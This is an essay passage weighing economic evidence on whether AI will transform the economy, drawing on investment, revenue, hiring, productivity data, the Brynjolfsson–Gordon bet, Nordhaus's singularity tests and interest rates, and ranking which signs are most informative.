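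High investment is good evidence that companies expect to sell a lot of AI soon, but they could be wrong. AI investment is forecast at 2.4 percent of American output in 2026. Spending on telecommunications networks peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s, and several network builders went bankrupt when demand grew more slowly than they had hoped. The internet still became as important as they expected, so even a crash in AI investment would be weak evidence about the 2040s.

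Wachter and Wachter forecast growth from AI investment by assuming that the companies investing expect at least to break even. On that assumption, the spending planned through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. American output would then be about 5 percentage points higher by 2030 than without AI, and up to 58 points higher if there were further jumps of the same size. The forecast depends on the companies' expectations being accurate.

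Faster economic growth alone would also not show that AI was making other businesses more productive, because building a data center adds to output even if nobody ever uses it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025.

Revenue is better evidence, because customers can stop paying if AI isn't useful to them. By Epoch AI's figures, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew nearly fivefold in 2025, but at the end of the year it was 8 percent of what the five big companies had invested and about 0.1 percent of American output. That total excludes AI sales by Google, Microsoft and other companies. Five years before a surge, one would expect revenue to be much larger than this or growing roughly as fast as it did in 2025.

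### Employment in exposed occupations

Before national output changed noticeably, firms about to reorganize around AI might stop replacing some of the workers who leave. The clearest sign of this so far is among young workers. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) describes a study by Brynjolfsson which found that AI was disproportionately affecting entry-level workers, especially those aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it.

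Broader measures show few job cuts because of AI. In a Census working paper on late 2025 and early 2026, only 2 percent of firms reported such cuts, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Two-thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to help employees with their tasks. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 6 percent of AI users had cut staff because of it and 5 percent had added staff.

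Steady employment is weaker evidence against a transformation than it may seem. Syverson pointed out in August 2026 that higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so customers buy more and firms need some of the workers they would otherwise have let go. The economy easily absorbed workers displaced by past general-purpose technologies, but he thinks it might not cope if AI raised annual productivity growth by 5 to 10 percentage points. Mass unemployment would therefore be a sign of a change much faster than electrification, but its absence does not rule out one as large as electrification.

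A fall in hiring can also have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, whom Ma quotes, accepts this explanation for the early cuts but attributes much of the later decline to AI, because employment kept falling while the industry's output grew.

### Why productivity has grown faster since 2022

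Syverson calculates that American output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. He starts in mid-2022 to exclude the pandemic, when productivity appeared to jump and then fell back, probably because of changes in which businesses were open and how busy they were.

If growth stayed 0.7 points a year faster for ten years, output per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise. Even if AI caused all of the extra growth, it would have contributed less per year than past general-purpose technologies did.

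The timing suggests that AI was not the only cause. Productivity growth picked up before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small. Americans had also begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, which can raise productivity by moving people into better-run firms. AI could still have become a cause later, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the speedup lasts.

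Daniel Rock, one of Brynjolfsson's coauthors, explains the timing differently. He thinks today's statistics reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that chatbots are too recent to have affected them, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by a colleague of both men. The productivity J-curve allows for such a delay, but it also fits many other starting dates.

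Syverson also checked whether productivity growth had sped up most in the industries that use AI most. He compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. Industries with more AI users improved more on average, but the relationship was so weak that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened it a lot, because productivity there accelerated strongly although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as large. But failing to fit the pattern isn't a good enough reason to exclude an industry, and with so few industries, a single one can decide the result.

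In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a rival explanation. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. If a firm with ten workers has only enough business for nine, and one leaves, its output per worker rises by 11 percent without any new technology.

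In Luck's analysis, growth in hours worked slowed most in the industries that had earlier kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million real conversations with Claude, predicted where hours growth slowed or where productivity accelerated. Total output grew no faster than before, whereas in the boom of the late 1990s its growth rose to about 5 percent a year.

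This is good evidence that AI was not the main cause through 2024, when Luck's detailed industry data end. The data don't cover the period since then, in which AI has become much more capable and more common. Luck also says that hours worked are falling now, whereas they rose in the early computer age, but official figures show that they grew by 0.4 percent in 2025.

Luck also reports that total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, grew only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. That counts against a technology boom, unless firms are making large complementary investments that the statistics miss.

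If Luck is right, productivity growth should fall back, because a firm can let its surplus workers go only once. If AI is the cause, growth should continue and be fastest in the industries that use AI most. We can't yet tell from the latest figures which explanation is right. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 while hours barely rose, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the whole year, growth was 2.1 percent.

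That equals the average since 1947, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so growth has only returned to its normal rate after an unusually slow period.

### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that American productivity growth in private business outside farming would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* puts the stakes at $400. Gordon pointed out that, by the figures he used, growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expected AI to raise growth, possibly after a dip while firms reorganized.

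Brynjolfsson is ahead in the bet. Output per hour grew an average of 2.2 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, or about 15.8 percent in total, on a Bureau of Labor Statistics measure close to the one in the bet. To average 1.8 percent a year over ten years, it has to rise 19.5 percent in total, so it needs to grow another 3.2 percent in the remaining 13 quarters, or about 1.0 percent a year.

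| Growth for the rest of the decade | Average for the decade | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 1.6% | Gordon |
| 1.1% a year, Gordon's figure for the 2010s | 1.84% | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.5% a year | 2.0% | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2% a year | 2.2% | Brynjolfsson |

Revisions could still change these figures. In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the running average from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mainly because Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Early estimates can also be too high. In February Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025 and wrote that the economy was entering a "harvest phase." The official figure published in August was 2.1 percent.

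If Brynjolfsson wins, Gordon will have been too pessimistic about growth in the 2020s, but AI won't necessarily be the reason, since productivity also rises when firms let go of surplus workers. A win also won't show that a transformation has begun, because 1.8 percent is below the postwar average.

### Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity," meaning a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs of its approach and concluded that it was not near. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains which of these signs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now monitors.

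| Nordhaus's sign | In the Stanford tracker? |
|---|---|
| Machines and other capital can easily replace labor | No, too hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | No, the ratio could rise at first and fall later |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes |
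| More productivity growth goes unmeasured | Not yet, no regular estimates |

The first and third signs are connected. If machines can do nearly all work, almost all income eventually goes to their owners, but if people remain essential as weak links, workers keep a substantial share however cheap the machines become.

Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford tracks 12 indicators in its Transformation Tracker. They include growth in output and energy use, interest rates, and capital's share of the price of electronics, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent, machines could make more machines without human labor.

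For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how much the readings normally vary around it. It then simulates many histories in which the trend goes flat after 2010. If the latest one-year average is higher than 95 percent of the simulated values, the lab calls it strong evidence of transformation. An average from the 80th to the 95th percentile is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory evidence.

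On July 1, 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four mild and six neutral:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of equipment; software compared with research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; both supply-chain measures of capital's share |

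The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation," though six of the 12 indicators reached at least the mild category. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, six or more would reach that category only about 2 percent of the time. But the indicators are far from independent, since three of the six, for instance, measure the growing importance of software and computing equipment.

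The two strong readings are also less striking than the label suggests, because the lab rates them against a flat line from 2010. Both indicators were already rising before 2019, and the lab describes both as continuing their old trend. Comparing them with a flat line is a reasonable way to detect a long, gradual shift toward capital, but a poor way to detect anything new that AI has done since 2022. Labor's share of output was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but that too may reflect a long trend rather than a recent effect of AI.

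Neutral readings are just as easy to misread. Data on American factory productivity in 1918 would have shown nothing unusual, even though a surge followed in the 1920s.

### What interest rates show about expectations

Investors who expected explosive growth to make them much richer soon would have little reason to save unless borrowers offered high interest. Companies would also compete to borrow for machines that had become very profitable. Both effects should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates before the growth begins.

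A standard formula for the first effect is

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their spending, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

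But investors are rarely certain. Suppose they think growth will stay at 2 percent for five years and may then jump to 30 percent. The table applies the same assumptions to a safe ten-year bond.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17% |

A one-in-ten chance of explosive growth adds less than a percentage point to interest rates, because a safe bond is worth most to people if that growth never comes, and its price mainly reflects that case. Normal interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within ten years, but weak evidence that they consider it impossible.

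The rate is even less informative about smaller changes in growth. If growth rose by 1.5 points five years from now, the ten-year rate would rise by only about 0.75 points, which government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide. Under this formula, a growth surge 25 years away would not affect the ten-year rate.

Uncertainty can hold rates down further. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Investors are unsure whether the booms will come and accept lower returns in exchange for safety. The extra return they demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises by about 3 percentage points. People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would lower rates.

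As a sign of coming widespread automation, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In July the yield was high, but not far outside its normal range. Even a much higher yield would only show what investors believed, and they have no more experience than economists in forecasting an economy run by machines.

Some people have bet directly on explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports a wager on whether, by the end of 2033, American output per person will rise within a single year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. But a dollar won after explosive growth would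 be worth less to people who had become much richer, so these odds have the same weakness as interest rates.

### Which signs to trust

The best early sign is how deeply firms use AI. Factories gained most from electricity after rebuilding around it, and AI would probably have to change how firms work before it could transform the economy. The most useful figures would be the share of firms that have redesigned their main processes around AI and how those firms perform against competitors. Nobody publishes these figures regularly yet, so hours of use and surveys about integration have to substitute for them.

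Today's shallow use of AI seems to justify a fairly large drop in the estimated chance of a surge in five years. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of seeing use this shallow is 20 percent if a surge is five years off and 80 percent otherwise. Seeing it would then lower a 50 percent forecast to 20 percent. The drop should be smaller for anyone who thinks AI can do much of the reorganizing itself, because firms could then go from shallow to deep use within a few years.

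AI revenue ranks second, especially revenue from businesses outside the technology industry, because it shows what AI is worth to its users. Hiring in occupations exposed to AI ranks third because, although it may change early, it also responds to interest rates, the business cycle and past overhiring. Investment ranks below both because it would look much the same before a successful boom as before a crash.

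Productivity growth and capital's share of income mainly help confirm a transformation that has already started. Productivity is the most important of these measures in the long run, because a transformation that never raised it would not meet the definition. Productivity growth above 3 percent for five years or more, led by the industries that use AI most, would be hard to explain by surplus workers or chance.

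The number of firms that use any AI hardly distinguishes the three possibilities, and neither does the result of Brynjolfsson and Gordon's bet. Interest rates are useful only for detecting a confident expectation of explosive growth.

None of these signs helps much in judging whether a surge will come in 25 years or never. In either case, we would expect shallow use, ordinary productivity growth and perhaps an investment boom that ends badly. Most of the signs are also weak evidence about manual work, since today's investment goes mainly into data centers. An early sign of wide use in manual work would be warehouses, hotels and care homes trying general-purpose robots and then ordering more with their own money.
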